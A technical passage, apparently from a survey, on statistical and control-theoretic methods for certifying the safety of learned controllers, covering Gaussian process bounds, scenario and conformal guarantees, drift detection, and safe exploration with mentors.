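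The engineer must therefore get the constant from physical knowledge, such as the maximum force of a spring. Sometimes no finite constant exists. For example, when a walking robot's foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, and a tiny difference in height determines whether the impact happens in this time step or the next.

### Gaussian processes

A Lipschitz constant sets the same worst-case limit everywhere on how fast a function can change. Gaussian process regression instead estimates the function, with an uncertainty that depends on the nearby data. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, y) specifies how strongly the function's values at x and y are correlated, and a parameter called the length scale usually determines how quickly this correlation fades with distance.

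Standard formulas use the measurements to compute a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every x. The standard deviation is small near the measured points and grows with distance from them. The engineer forms a confidence band from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x) and checks whether the safety condition holds for every function inside it.

The guarantee depends on the width β. A safety proof requires the band to contain one fixed, unknown function at every point simultaneously. Setting β = 2 covers about 95% of a normal distribution, but that figure applies only to a single point and assumes the function was drawn from the Gaussian process.

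Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of β that achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ:

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

The second term accounts for noise. R is an assumed limit on how widely the noise spreads, K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, and λ is the noise variance used in the regression. An engineer who knows R can compute this term from the data.

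The first term, ‖f‖, is the norm of the unknown function in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that the kernel defines. The norm is larger for functions that are taller or vary faster. For a squared exponential kernel, which is shaped like a bell curve, a bump with the same shape and width as the kernel and height 3 has norm 3. A bell-shaped bump narrower than about 0.71 length scales has an infinite norm, so no value of β would cover it. The engineer has to assume that the real function belongs to the space and that its norm is below a known number.

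### The trouble with the function norm

Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is wrong. They ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller while trying to avoid unsafe settings, 10,000 times on a function with a known norm of 10. They set the formula to allow failures in at most 1% of runs.

| How the width β was chosen | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
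| Formula, with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |

According to Fiedler and colleagues, published implementations of such algorithms replace the formula for β with a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4. This often works in practice, but it invalidates the theoretical guarantee. In a separate test on 100 random functions, a band with β = 2 failed to contain the function in 27% of cases on average. The failure rate varied greatly between functions, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on the next.

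The formula avoided violations when the norm was right, but Fiedler and colleagues knew the norm only because they had constructed the function themselves. They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to derive a numerical upper limit from realistic engineering knowledge. If an engineer chooses a very large number as a precaution, the band can become so wide that the algorithm can't show any new setting to be safe. It is also hard to judge which numbers are large, because an engineer may have a sense of how fast a motor can respond, but not of whether its response function has a norm of 10 or 1,000.

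One proposal is to determine which settings are safe from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the score can change between settings, instead of from the Gaussian process's uncertainty band. Suppose a setting is safe if its score is at least 0.5, and one tested setting has a measured score of 1. If the measurement error is at most 0.1 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, every setting within a distance of (1 − 0.1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 is safe. The Gaussian process then only helps to choose which safe setting to try next, so an error in its band cannot cause a violation. This is an improvement because a limit on the slope has a physical meaning, but the engineer still has to know that limit.

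Other researchers try to estimate the norm from data. The natural starting point is the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the measurements. The true function passes through them as well (if there is no noise), so its norm is at least as large. As with sampled slopes, the data provide only a lower limit. Three recent methods go further:

- Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, estimate an upper limit from the data and treat the norm as a local property, so that one complicated region doesn't widen the band everywhere.
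- Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, provide statistical guarantees for their estimate and tested the method on a real inverted pendulum.
- *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) infers the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as the number of samples grows.

None of these methods can work without further assumptions, such as which functions are likely to occur, because a bump between the measured points can make the norm arbitrarily large. They may well choose better values than a fixed β of 2, but they replace one unverified assumption with another.

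### Hidden states

The methods above assume that the sensors measure every state component. In practice, some components are often hidden, such as the temperature inside a battery. Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, certify such environments from noisy outputs alone. They assume that the dynamics are polynomial with a known form and unknown coefficients. Their method has four steps:

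1. Choose a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the engineer believes about the coefficients and the starting state before seeing the data.
2. Draw many sets of coefficients and starting states that are plausible given the data. A sampling algorithm proposes values, simulates the hidden trajectory, and is more likely to keep the values if the simulated outputs match the recorded ones.
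3. Use sum-of-squares programming to find one barrier certificate that is valid for all the sampled environments.
4. Test the certificate on a fresh set of sampled environments and reject it if it fails for any of them.

The method was tried on a simulated neuron with two state components, only one of which the sensors measured. Each record contained 2,000 noisy outputs. The search for a certificate used 696 sampled environments, and the test used 232. A certificate that passes the test is valid for the real environment with at least 95% probability, at 99.9% confidence.

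In 50 repetitions, 36 certificates passed the test, and all 36 were valid for the real environment. This agrees with the theory, but 36 successes are too few to confirm the 95% figure, since they are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%. The task was also easier than certifying a fully unknown system, because the equation with the nonlinear term was fully known and the data only had to determine three coefficients in the other, linear equation.

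The 95% figure depends on treating the real environment as one more draw from the same distribution as the samples. This is justified only if the prior is correct, the assumed form of the dynamics includes every term and hidden component, and the samples are practically independent. Lefringhausen and colleagues checked the last condition and kept only about one sample in 150 to reduce correlations. The method also doesn't design a controller, so it can certify only an environment without inputs or one with a fixed controller already in the loop.

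### How much uncertainty can feedback handle?

A controller that keeps learning during operation might seem able to cope with almost any nonlinear environment. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How Much Uncertainty Can Be Dealt with by Feedback?*, proved that there is a limit even for a very simple class:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t)

Xie and Guo studied a system whose state is a single number, with a bounded disturbance w and an input whose effect is known exactly. The function f is unknown but satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c for some constant c. The controller can use the whole history of states and inputs, with no restriction on how. They proved that if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, some feedback law keeps the state bounded for every such f. If L is at or above this number, for every feedback law there is some f in the class that makes the state grow without limit.

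A calculation for one natural strategy, ignoring the disturbance and the constant c, shows where this number comes from. Suppose the states visited so far span an interval of width W, and the latest state extended this interval by a distance d. The nearest state with a known outcome is then d away, so the controller can predict f only to within Ld. It aims for the middle of the interval, but the next state may land up to Ld from the middle, which is Ld − W/2 beyond the end of the interval.

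If this worst case happens at every step, each extension depends on the previous two:

d(k+1) = (L + 1/2) d(k) − L d(k−1)

Suppose the first two states are a distance of 1 apart. For L = 2, the next extensions are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.375. The next would be negative, so the state lands back inside the interval, which stops growing at a width of about 5.6. For L = 3, the extensions are 2.5, 5.75 and 12.6, and they keep growing. The behavior changes at L = 3/2 + √2, where the equation z² − (L + 1/2)z + L = 0 begins to have real solutions greater than 1.

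The theorem concerns a controller that learns while the state can travel anywhere. It doesn't rule out a certificate for a bounded region that the engineer has already sampled densely. Shorter time steps also help, because the state changes less between steps. Anand and Zamani's pendulum has a Lipschitz constant of only 1.1 at steps of 0.01 seconds, although the theorem doesn't cover it because it has two state components.

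No such limit exists if f is linear. When f(x) = ax and there is no disturbance, a single transition from a nonzero state determines a, and the controller can cancel ax from the next step on, however large a is.

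## What do randomly sampled trajectories guarantee?

An engineer who cannot list the functions in the dynamics or bound their slope can still run the controlled system many times and count the failures. This method assumes nothing about the equations, but the recorded runs must be a random sample of the runs the system will make later. The failure count gives an upper bound on how often the system fails, not a proof that it never does.

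### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other runs. The probability that N runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^N. If p were above 1 − δ^(1/N), this probability would be below δ. After N runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

If a pendulum stays upright in each of 150 runs, its failure probability is at most 2.0% at 95% confidence, or 3.0% at 99% confidence.

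The formula is the same for any dynamics and any number of state components, and the engineer doesn't need the controller's weights. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers that a vendor supplies as sealed programs, so the buyer sees only which action follows each observation. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the formula to records with failures. This bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in N runs would have a probability of exactly δ. One fall in 150 runs raises the limit from 2.0% to 3.1%. One simulated robot failed in 81 of 10,000 runs, which gave a limit of 1.04%. The paper counts a run as a failure if the robot breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task, because otherwise a controller could pass by ending every run early.

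These limits assume that the engineer chose the controller and the number of runs before seeing any results. Someone who tries 20 controllers for 150 runs each, and keeps one that never failed, may just have picked a lucky one. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this and raises the limit from 2.0% to 3.9%. Ending a test early because the results look good also requires a correction. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) derives a corrected limit for AI agents. It applies to the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and it stays valid if the developer checks the result after every session.

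Showing that failures are rare requires many runs. To show at 95% confidence that a controller fails at most once in a million runs, the engineer needs 2,995,731 runs without a failure, which would take almost a year at ten seconds per run. For a limit of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion runs.

The same paper reduces this number by combining sampling with proof. If a proof rules out failures everywhere except in a small region, only that region needs sampling. Suppose a certificate rules out failures from 99.9% of a pendulum's starting states, weighted by how often they occur. If the pendulum fails at most once in a thousand runs from the remaining states, it fails at most once in a million runs overall. About 3,000 successful runs from the remaining states are enough to show the one-in-a-thousand bound. The reduction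 in runs depends on the certificate's assumptions, such as a noise bound or a complete dictionary.

### The scenario approach

The zero-failure bound doesn't apply if the engineer used the runs to design something, because the design will succeed on the runs that shaped it. The scenario approach corrects for this. The engineer draws N random cases, called scenarios, and solves an optimisation problem with one constraint per scenario. A theorem then bounds the probability that the solution violates the constraint of a new scenario.

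For example, suppose we want the smallest limit on the pendulum's tilt that no recorded run exceeded. The answer is the largest tilt in the record, and deleting any run other than the one that reached it would leave the answer unchanged. More generally, if a convex optimisation problem has d decision variables, at most d scenarios determine the solution.

Campi and Garatti turned this fact into a guarantee in 2008. As Samari and colleagues present the theorem, a new scenario violates the solution with probability at most ε, at confidence 1 − δ, if

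Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to i = d − 1.

Here N is the number of scenarios, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. With one decision variable, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^N, and the formula becomes the zero-failure bound. For N = 150, d = 5 and ε = 0.06, the five terms add up to 0.0499, so an engineer who fits five decision variables to 150 runs can guarantee a violation probability of at most 6.0% at 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives the same limit for a fixed design that failed in four of the 150 runs, so each additional decision variable raises the limit as much as one additional failure would.

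A simpler condition, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), requires somewhat more data. For ε = 0.01 and d = 5 variables, it requires about 1,600 scenarios at 95% confidence. Reducing δ from 5% to one in ten billion raises this only to about 5,600, whereas reducing ε by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten.

The theorem requires the problem to be convex and to have a unique solution for every possible sample (*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, 2013).

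Many barrier certificate methods treat single states as scenarios. A limit on the share of states that violate the certificate guarantees little about whole trajectories, because the controller could steer every trajectory through those states.

### Certifying a learned barrier function

In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) avoid this problem by using whole trajectories as scenarios. They draw starting states at random, record T steps from each, and train a small neural network B to act as a barrier certificate. Any rise in B over a recorded step must be less than 1/T of the gap between B's highest value on the starting states and its lowest value on the unsafe states, so the guarantee covers only T steps.

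Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the number of weights doesn't limit how many trajectories determine the result. Rickard and colleagues instead find a *compression set*, a subset of the trajectories from which the same training procedure would produce the same network. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts from fixed weights and adjusts them to reduce the worst violation in the compression set.
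2. If a trajectory outside the set has at least as large a violation and would push the weights in a conflicting direction, the algorithm adds it to the set and follows its direction.
3. If the final network still violates the condition on some trajectories, the algorithm removes the compression set from the data and trains again. All removed trajectories count towards the final compression set.

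If a new trajectory violated the certificate, adding it to the data would change the compression set, so the probability of a violation is at most the probability of such a change. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) gives an upper bound on the probability of a change, and this bound is smaller for smaller compression sets. *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025) derives related bounds with fewer technical conditions.

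Rickard and colleagues compared the resulting limits with those from counting unsafe runs. Each test used 1,000 simulated trajectories and a confidence level of 99.999%.

| Simulated environment | Limit from the learned certificate | Limit from counting unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two state components, every run safe | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Eight state components, every run safe | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Two state components, about 1% of runs unsafe | 38.8% | 4.2% |

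Counting gave a smaller upper limit on the failure rate every time, because a safe trajectory can still violate the certificate. Even the 1.8% figure is higher than necessary, since the zero-failure formula gives 1.1% for the same data. In the first environment, finding the certificate took more than two hours on average, while counting took seven seconds. Counting is therefore the better choice for an engineer who only wants to know the failure rate. Rickard and colleagues value the certificate for other reasons, mainly as a step towards designing controllers. In their experiments, they checked the conditions on starting and unsafe states only at a dense set of points, so the certificate could violate those conditions between the points.

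The difficulty of separating safe from unsafe trajectories matters more than the number of state components. In the two-component environment, trajectories first approach the unsafe set and then turn away, which makes a certificate harder to find than in the eight-component one.

For a simulated electric motor, 1,000 trajectories gave a limit of 1% at 99% confidence. An earlier method based on Lipschitz constants used 257,149 single transitions at the same confidence, but if the constants are correct, it proved that the motor is always safe. In an environment with four state components, the earlier method would have given practically no confidence even with 10¹⁹ transitions, while 1,000 trajectories gave a limit of 2.0%.

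A real machine also moves between the recorded instants. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, account for this movement by tightening the condition on B, but this requires Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the certificate. With 1,000 trajectories of a jet engine model, they obtained a limit of 1.5% at 99% confidence. With only 100 trajectories of a four-component environment, the limit was 21% at 99.999% confidence.

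### Conformal prediction

A robot that shares a room with people needs to know how far its predictions of their movements could be off. Conformal prediction gives a limit on such errors. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard method:

1. Record K calibration runs and compute one score for each, such as the largest prediction error during the run.
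2. Sort the scores and select the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Call it C.
3. The score of a new run is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the K + 1 runs would not change their joint probability. Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to take any position among the K + 1 scores. With 150 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 144th smallest score, and the new score is at most C with probability at least 144/151, or about 95.4%.

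In an example from Lindemann and colleagues, a robot has to come within 0.6 units of two locations that it knows only from noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and C is the bound on that score computed from calibration runs. The robot plans a path that comes within 0.6 − C of the measured locations, which brings it within 0.6 of the real ones with at least 95% probability. In 500 repetitions at each calibration size, C covered the new sensor errors in 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration runs, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

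The method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ calibration runs, which is 19 for a 5% failure probability and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer runs, the required position lies beyond the largest score and the method gives no finite limit.

### Coverage on average and in a particular situation

The zero-failure formula requires 59 successful runs for a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, about three times the conformal minimum of 19. The conformal guarantee is weaker because its 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded. Some sets happen to contain mostly small errors, which makes C too low. With 150 calibration runs and continuously distributed scores, C covers between about 92% and 98% of future runs for nine out of ten calibration sets. An engineer who wants confidence in a particular calibration set has to select a higher score or record more runs.

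The guarantee is also an average over situations. Suppose 10% of a pendulum's runs are in strong wind. A 95% overall success rate could then mean that every calm run succeeds and half of the windy ones fail. According to Lindemann and colleagues, no method can guarantee coverage in every situation without further assumptions, such as a finite number of situations. If wind is the only difference that matters, the engineer can calibrate separately for calm and windy runs, but 150 runs would include only about 15 windy ones, fewer than the minimum of 19.

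Another option is to divide each score by an estimate of the situation's difficulty. The limits are then wider in wind and tighter in calm air, which usually makes them more useful. But the guarantee still holds only on average over all runs, so if the difficulty estimate is poor, the limits can fail too often in windy runs.

### Why the steps within a run are not independent samples

Suppose a pendulum falls from 10% of its starting states and stays upright from the rest. An engineer picks a starting state at random and records a run of 10,000 steps in which the pendulum doesn't fall, an outcome with a 90% chance. Treating the steps as independent samples would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure probability at 95% confidence, below the true 10%. Only the starting state was drawn at random, so the run counts as one sample, and the correct limit is 95%.

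Samari and colleagues note that each independent sample therefore needs its own trajectory, which is slow, costly and disruptive on a real machine. They consider these methods mainly suited to simulators. But a guarantee from simulated runs applies only to the simulator, and Lindemann and colleagues point out that reality always differs from it. In the pulse experiment, by contrast, five transitions from a single run were enough to identify the linear environment, because linearity connects the steps in a known way.

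Conformal methods handle this dependence by computing one score per trajectory. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) assumes only that whole trajectories are exchangeable, so errors within a trajectory can be correlated. It also warns against calibrating on the trajectories used to train the predictor, since errors on those have a different distribution. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the largest state-estimation error at any sampled time as the score. Computing this score requires the true state during calibration, but the controller doesn't need it later.

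The runs also have to be independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator and draw new starting conditions and noise for every run. If a motor heats up from run to run, 150 consecutive runs on one hot afternoon may be weak evidence of how the system behaves on a cold morning.

### A new controller needs new runs

The guarantee applies to one fixed controller. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) includes this condition in its theorem on the failure probability of a motion plan. If an engineer changes the controller after 150 successful runs, the environment will visit different states, and the old runs no longer bound the failure rate. The same problem arises with a controller that keeps learning during operation, because every update changes it.

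Part of the old guarantee can sometimes carry over to a new controller. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), a robot moves among other agents that react to it, so each new controller changes how they behave. Conformal prediction gives a safe distance q for the current controller. The planner designs the next controller to keep a distance of q + M, where M is a margin for the increase in prediction errors that the change of controller may cause. If M is large enough to cover that increase, the new controller is safe with high probability before anyone has run it. To choose M, the engineer needs to know something about how strongly the other agents react, which the old runs alone do not contain.

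### Detecting a change in conditions

A fixed controller can fail more often when conditions change. In experiments by GS and colleagues, a simulated robot passed the test without noise, with an upper limit of 3.3% on its failure rate. That limit was correct only for noise-free runs. When the researchers added random noise to the robot's observations and actions, scaled to 10% of their ranges, it failed in 68% of runs. Noise on the actions alone had almost no effect.

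*Conformal test martingales* can detect such a change while the system is in use. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes them as bets against exchangeability. The test ranks each new score among all the scores so far. If the runs are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so nobody can profit on average from betting on the ranks.

For example, a test can start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 whenever a new score falls in the upper half of the ranking, and by 0.5 whenever it falls in the lower half. An alarm sounds when the stake reaches 100. If the runs are exchangeable, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test continues. If a sensor fault puts every new score in the upper half from the start, the alarm sounds after twelve runs.

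Three recent papers examine how well such tests work in practice:

- *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that scores from after the change gradually enter the ranking and make later ones look normal. One remedy is to compare every new score with a fixed set of reference runs, with a penalty for the limited size of that set.
- *WATCH* (2025) develops a weighted version of the test for monitoring deployed AI systems.
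- *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows that a monitor's scores can depend on one another, for example because they come from overlapping stretches of data. The scores are then not exchangeable even if the environment has not changed.

As with noise bounds, the data can refute the assumption but not confirm it. A test that has detected no change for a year cannot rule out a change next month, and it can detect that change only after it has affected some runs.

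### Correcting for a bounded change

An engineer who expects conditions to change can add a margin to the guarantee. If no kind of run becomes more than five times as common as it was in the sample, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold. The limit of 2.0% from 150 successful runs then becomes 10%.

Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration score by how much more or less common its conditions have become. This is valid only if the engineer knows these weights and the same conditions still lead to the same distribution of outcomes. The method can correct for more frequent wind, but not for a worn joint that makes the pendulum respond differently to the same wind.

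Robust conformal prediction assumes only a limit on how much the probability of any event can change. If that limit is three percentage points, the engineer can calibrate for 98% coverage to guarantee 95% after the change, which raises the minimum number of runs from 19 to 49. If the limit is five points or more, no finite threshold guarantees 95%. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to detect failures of a two-armed robot, lists wear, sensor drift and different operators as possible causes of such changes. It recommends recalibrating during long deployments because the original guarantee does not strictly hold after these changes.

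*When Environments Shift* (2026) presents a way to recalibrate a planner without waiting for new runs. It assumes that the change in the environment depends on a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic trajectories for the observed density, and the planner calibrates on those. The approach worked in a traffic simulator, but its guarantee depends on how closely the synthetic trajectories match the real ones.

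Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the distribution. It raises its threshold after each score above the threshold and lowers it slightly after each other score. The long-run share of scores above the threshold approaches the chosen level, even if conditions keep changing. The method guarantees nothing about any particular run, and it becomes more cautious only after an error. This can be acceptable for a robot that has room to brake after misjudging a distance, but not for one that crashes whenever it makes such an error.

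## Can enough data be collected without causing harm?

Learning how an environment responds requires varying its inputs, and an untested input may cause a failure, such as a pendulum falling. In a linear environment without noise, a tiny, harmless pulse is enough. With noise the pulse has to be larger, and in a nonlinear environment small movements reveal only the dynamics nearby, so in these cases the most informative experiments are often the most dangerous.

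### Starting small

Suppose an engineer knows that

x(t+1) = x(t) + bu(t) + w(t)

where the strength b of the motor is between 0.5 and 4, the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size, and states beyond ±1 are unsafe. The controller u = −0.3x keeps the state within ±1 for every such b, so the engineer can always fall back on it. A faster controller needs larger inputs, and the engineer wants to know how large an input is safe when the state is zero.

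An input of 0.05 is certainly safe, but it would leave an uncertainty of ±2 in b. The engineer instead applies the largest input that is safe for every b still consistent with the data. This table shows the results if the true value of b is 1, every test starts from zero, and the disturbance is zero each time.

| Test | Largest b still possible | Largest safe input | Range of b after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
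| 1 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.56 to 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.87 to 1.13 |

After each test, the engineer can safely use a larger input, which makes the next test more precise. The inputs approach 0.8, not far below the 0.9 that would be safe if the engineer knew b exactly.

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this rule by requiring the state to stay in a safety region for a chosen number of steps under every system in an initial uncertainty set that agrees with the measurements so far. For linear systems, *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (2020) gives an algorithm that chooses where to start each one-step experiment. The algorithm either recovers the true dynamics safely or proves that no safe sequence of experiments can. In the motor example, safe learning would be impossible without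 an upper limit on b, because no input other than zero would be safe.

The initial limit is also the weak point. If the engineer had assumed that b is at most 2 when it is really 4, the first test would have used an input of 0.45 and taken the state to 1.8. The engineer would have learned from the data that the assumption was wrong, but only by causing an accident.

### Enlarging the safe set without resets

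A drone in flight cannot jump back to a chosen starting state between experiments. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, learn nonlinear dynamics from a single trajectory with no resets. They describe the unknown function by a Gaussian process confidence band, and every function inside the band is a candidate for the real environment. Their basic algorithm repeats four steps:

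1. Start in a set of states already known to be safe.
2. Find a plan that respects all constraints and ends in the safe set under every candidate. Under at least one candidate, the plan must also pass through a state where the band is still wide.
3. Carry out the plan and record the transitions.
4. Narrow the band and repeat, until no safe plan leads to an uncertain state.

The drone may never reach the uncertain state it was aiming for, because nobody can steer an unknown system exactly. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it still learns something. If the drone stays close to the predicted path, it measures the dynamics near the uncertain state. If it strays far, the prediction must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the recorded transitions include that place.

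This argument depends on how quickly small errors grow. If the controlled system has a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, an error of one unit per step adds up to at most 57 units after 20 steps. With a constant of 2, the limit is about a million units, so the argument guarantees a useful measurement only if the plan targets much greater uncertainty.

The first theorem guarantees, with a probability the engineer chooses, that the system never violates a constraint and that exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then the algorithm has found essentially every plan that is safe with a small margin and reachable through other safe plans. The reachability condition excludes some good plans. For example, a robot might be safe stopping in front of a ditch or jumping across at full speed, but fall in at every speed in between. An algorithm that only extends what it already knows to be safe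 would never discover the jump.

A second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only where better knowledge could improve performance. It always keeps a safe route back to the safe set available but doesn't have to take it. Prajapat and colleagues prove that its final plan is close to the best reachable one over a fixed number of steps.

Both theorems require a good deal of prior knowledge:

- The engineer knows a starting set and a controller that keeps every candidate environment inside it. The system can also move between any two states in the set within a limited time.
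- The unknown function has a norm below a known limit. As Fiedler and colleagues found, engineers have no practical way to derive such a limit.
- The noise has a known bound, and the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous.
- For SageDynX, the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within a small tolerance.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on simulations of a racing car with four state components and a drone with six. They measured how far each vehicle was from where it would have been with a controller that knew the exact dynamics. The total distance over time was about a tenth of the total for either a controller that never learned or one that explored for 500 steps (the drone) or 1,000 steps (the car) before starting the task. Computing one sequence of inputs for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use. The simulations don't show how an engineer would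 find a safe starting set for a real drone.

### Staying safe without learning

An engineer who only needs safety doesn't need informative data. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) considers environments whose equations are known except for some constants θ, such as drag coefficients. The constants enter the equations linearly, and their size has a known limit. The safe states are those where a function h(x) is zero or positive.

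The controller keeps an estimate of θ and chooses inputs that would be safe if the estimate were right. To prove that this works even when the estimate is wrong, Kamaldar defines an energy with three parts:

−ln(h/(1 + h)) + κV + ½ eᵀΓ⁻¹e

V is a Lyapunov function, e is the error in the estimate, κ is a positive weight and Γ is a positive definite matrix. The first part grows without limit as h approaches zero. The update rule for the estimate cancels every term through which the unknown error could raise the energy. The remaining terms can raise it only at a limited rate, so the energy stays finite over any finite time, and the state never reaches the edge of the safe set.

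The proof holds without persistency of excitation because, near the edge, the update pushes the estimate towards values that imply greater danger, whether or not they are accurate. The estimate is certain to converge to the real constants only if the inputs are persistently exciting. Data from a car driven at constant speed, for example, show the total resistance but not how much comes from the air and how much from the tyres. The car can keep a safe distance for years without producing the data needed to certify a different controller at a higher speed.

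Kamaldar tested the method in simulations of a car, a wheeled robot and a drone. The proof assumes that the input affects the safety margin directly and can be as large as necessary, but a motor with a torque limit may be too weak to apply the required input. The proof also assumes continuous time, whereas a computer updates its estimate at intervals, and the correction can become arbitrarily strong as h approaches zero.

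### Environments with traps

A reinforcement learning agent is a controller that learns from rewards. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, either because every state is reachable from every other or because someone resets the environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. The agent starts with no information about its environment except that some computer program could describe the probabilities of what it observes. The paper examines what happens if the agent must be *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every such environment it eventually performs as well as possible from the situation it is then in.

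They first prove that the agent has to keep trying everything repeatedly. Suppose it has pressed a certain button 99 times, with poor results, and never presses it again. Its experience is also consistent with an environment where the 100th press brings maximal rewards forever. In that environment the agent would stay far from optimal, so it cannot stop at 99 presses, or at any other number. Like the hidden hump in the first section, this argument uses two environments that both fit all the data and differ only in what has not been tried.

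Repeating a small risk makes destruction likely. If each attempt at some course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Under the theorem, the agent will, with probability 1, be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself.

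The result assumes that the real environment offers no way to obtain near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that accepts missing an opportunity. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A second action either gives no reward until some unknown time and 1 at every step from then on, or never gives any reward. A Bayesian agent that weighs these possibilities tries the second action at the start. If a test at step 100 fails, the agent puts the probability that the action will never give a reward at about 99%, and it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain. Because the agent gives up the guarantee of optimality, it does not have to keep testing. Whether it is safe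 then depends on its prior probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. However, Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe overall. The mentor makes exploration safe, but Mentee may still enter a trap while pursuing rewards if it has generalised badly from what it observed.

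### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) tries to bound the total risk. At each step the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The aim is for the agent to survive nearly as often as the mentor would, while asking for help less and less often.

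Advice is useful only if it carries over to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the mentor's own action in x, by at most L times the distance between x and x′. This resembles the Lipschitz assumption for unknown dynamics, but it concerns the safety of reusing the mentor's advice.

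Even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that rarely asks questions may not avoid catastrophe. In the paper's counterexample, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. The interval consists of many short sections, each with its own correct action, and advice about one section doesn't help with the next. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, a wrong action causes catastrophe with a probability of only 0.000025 on average. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. In general, if the share of steps with a question goes to zero, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

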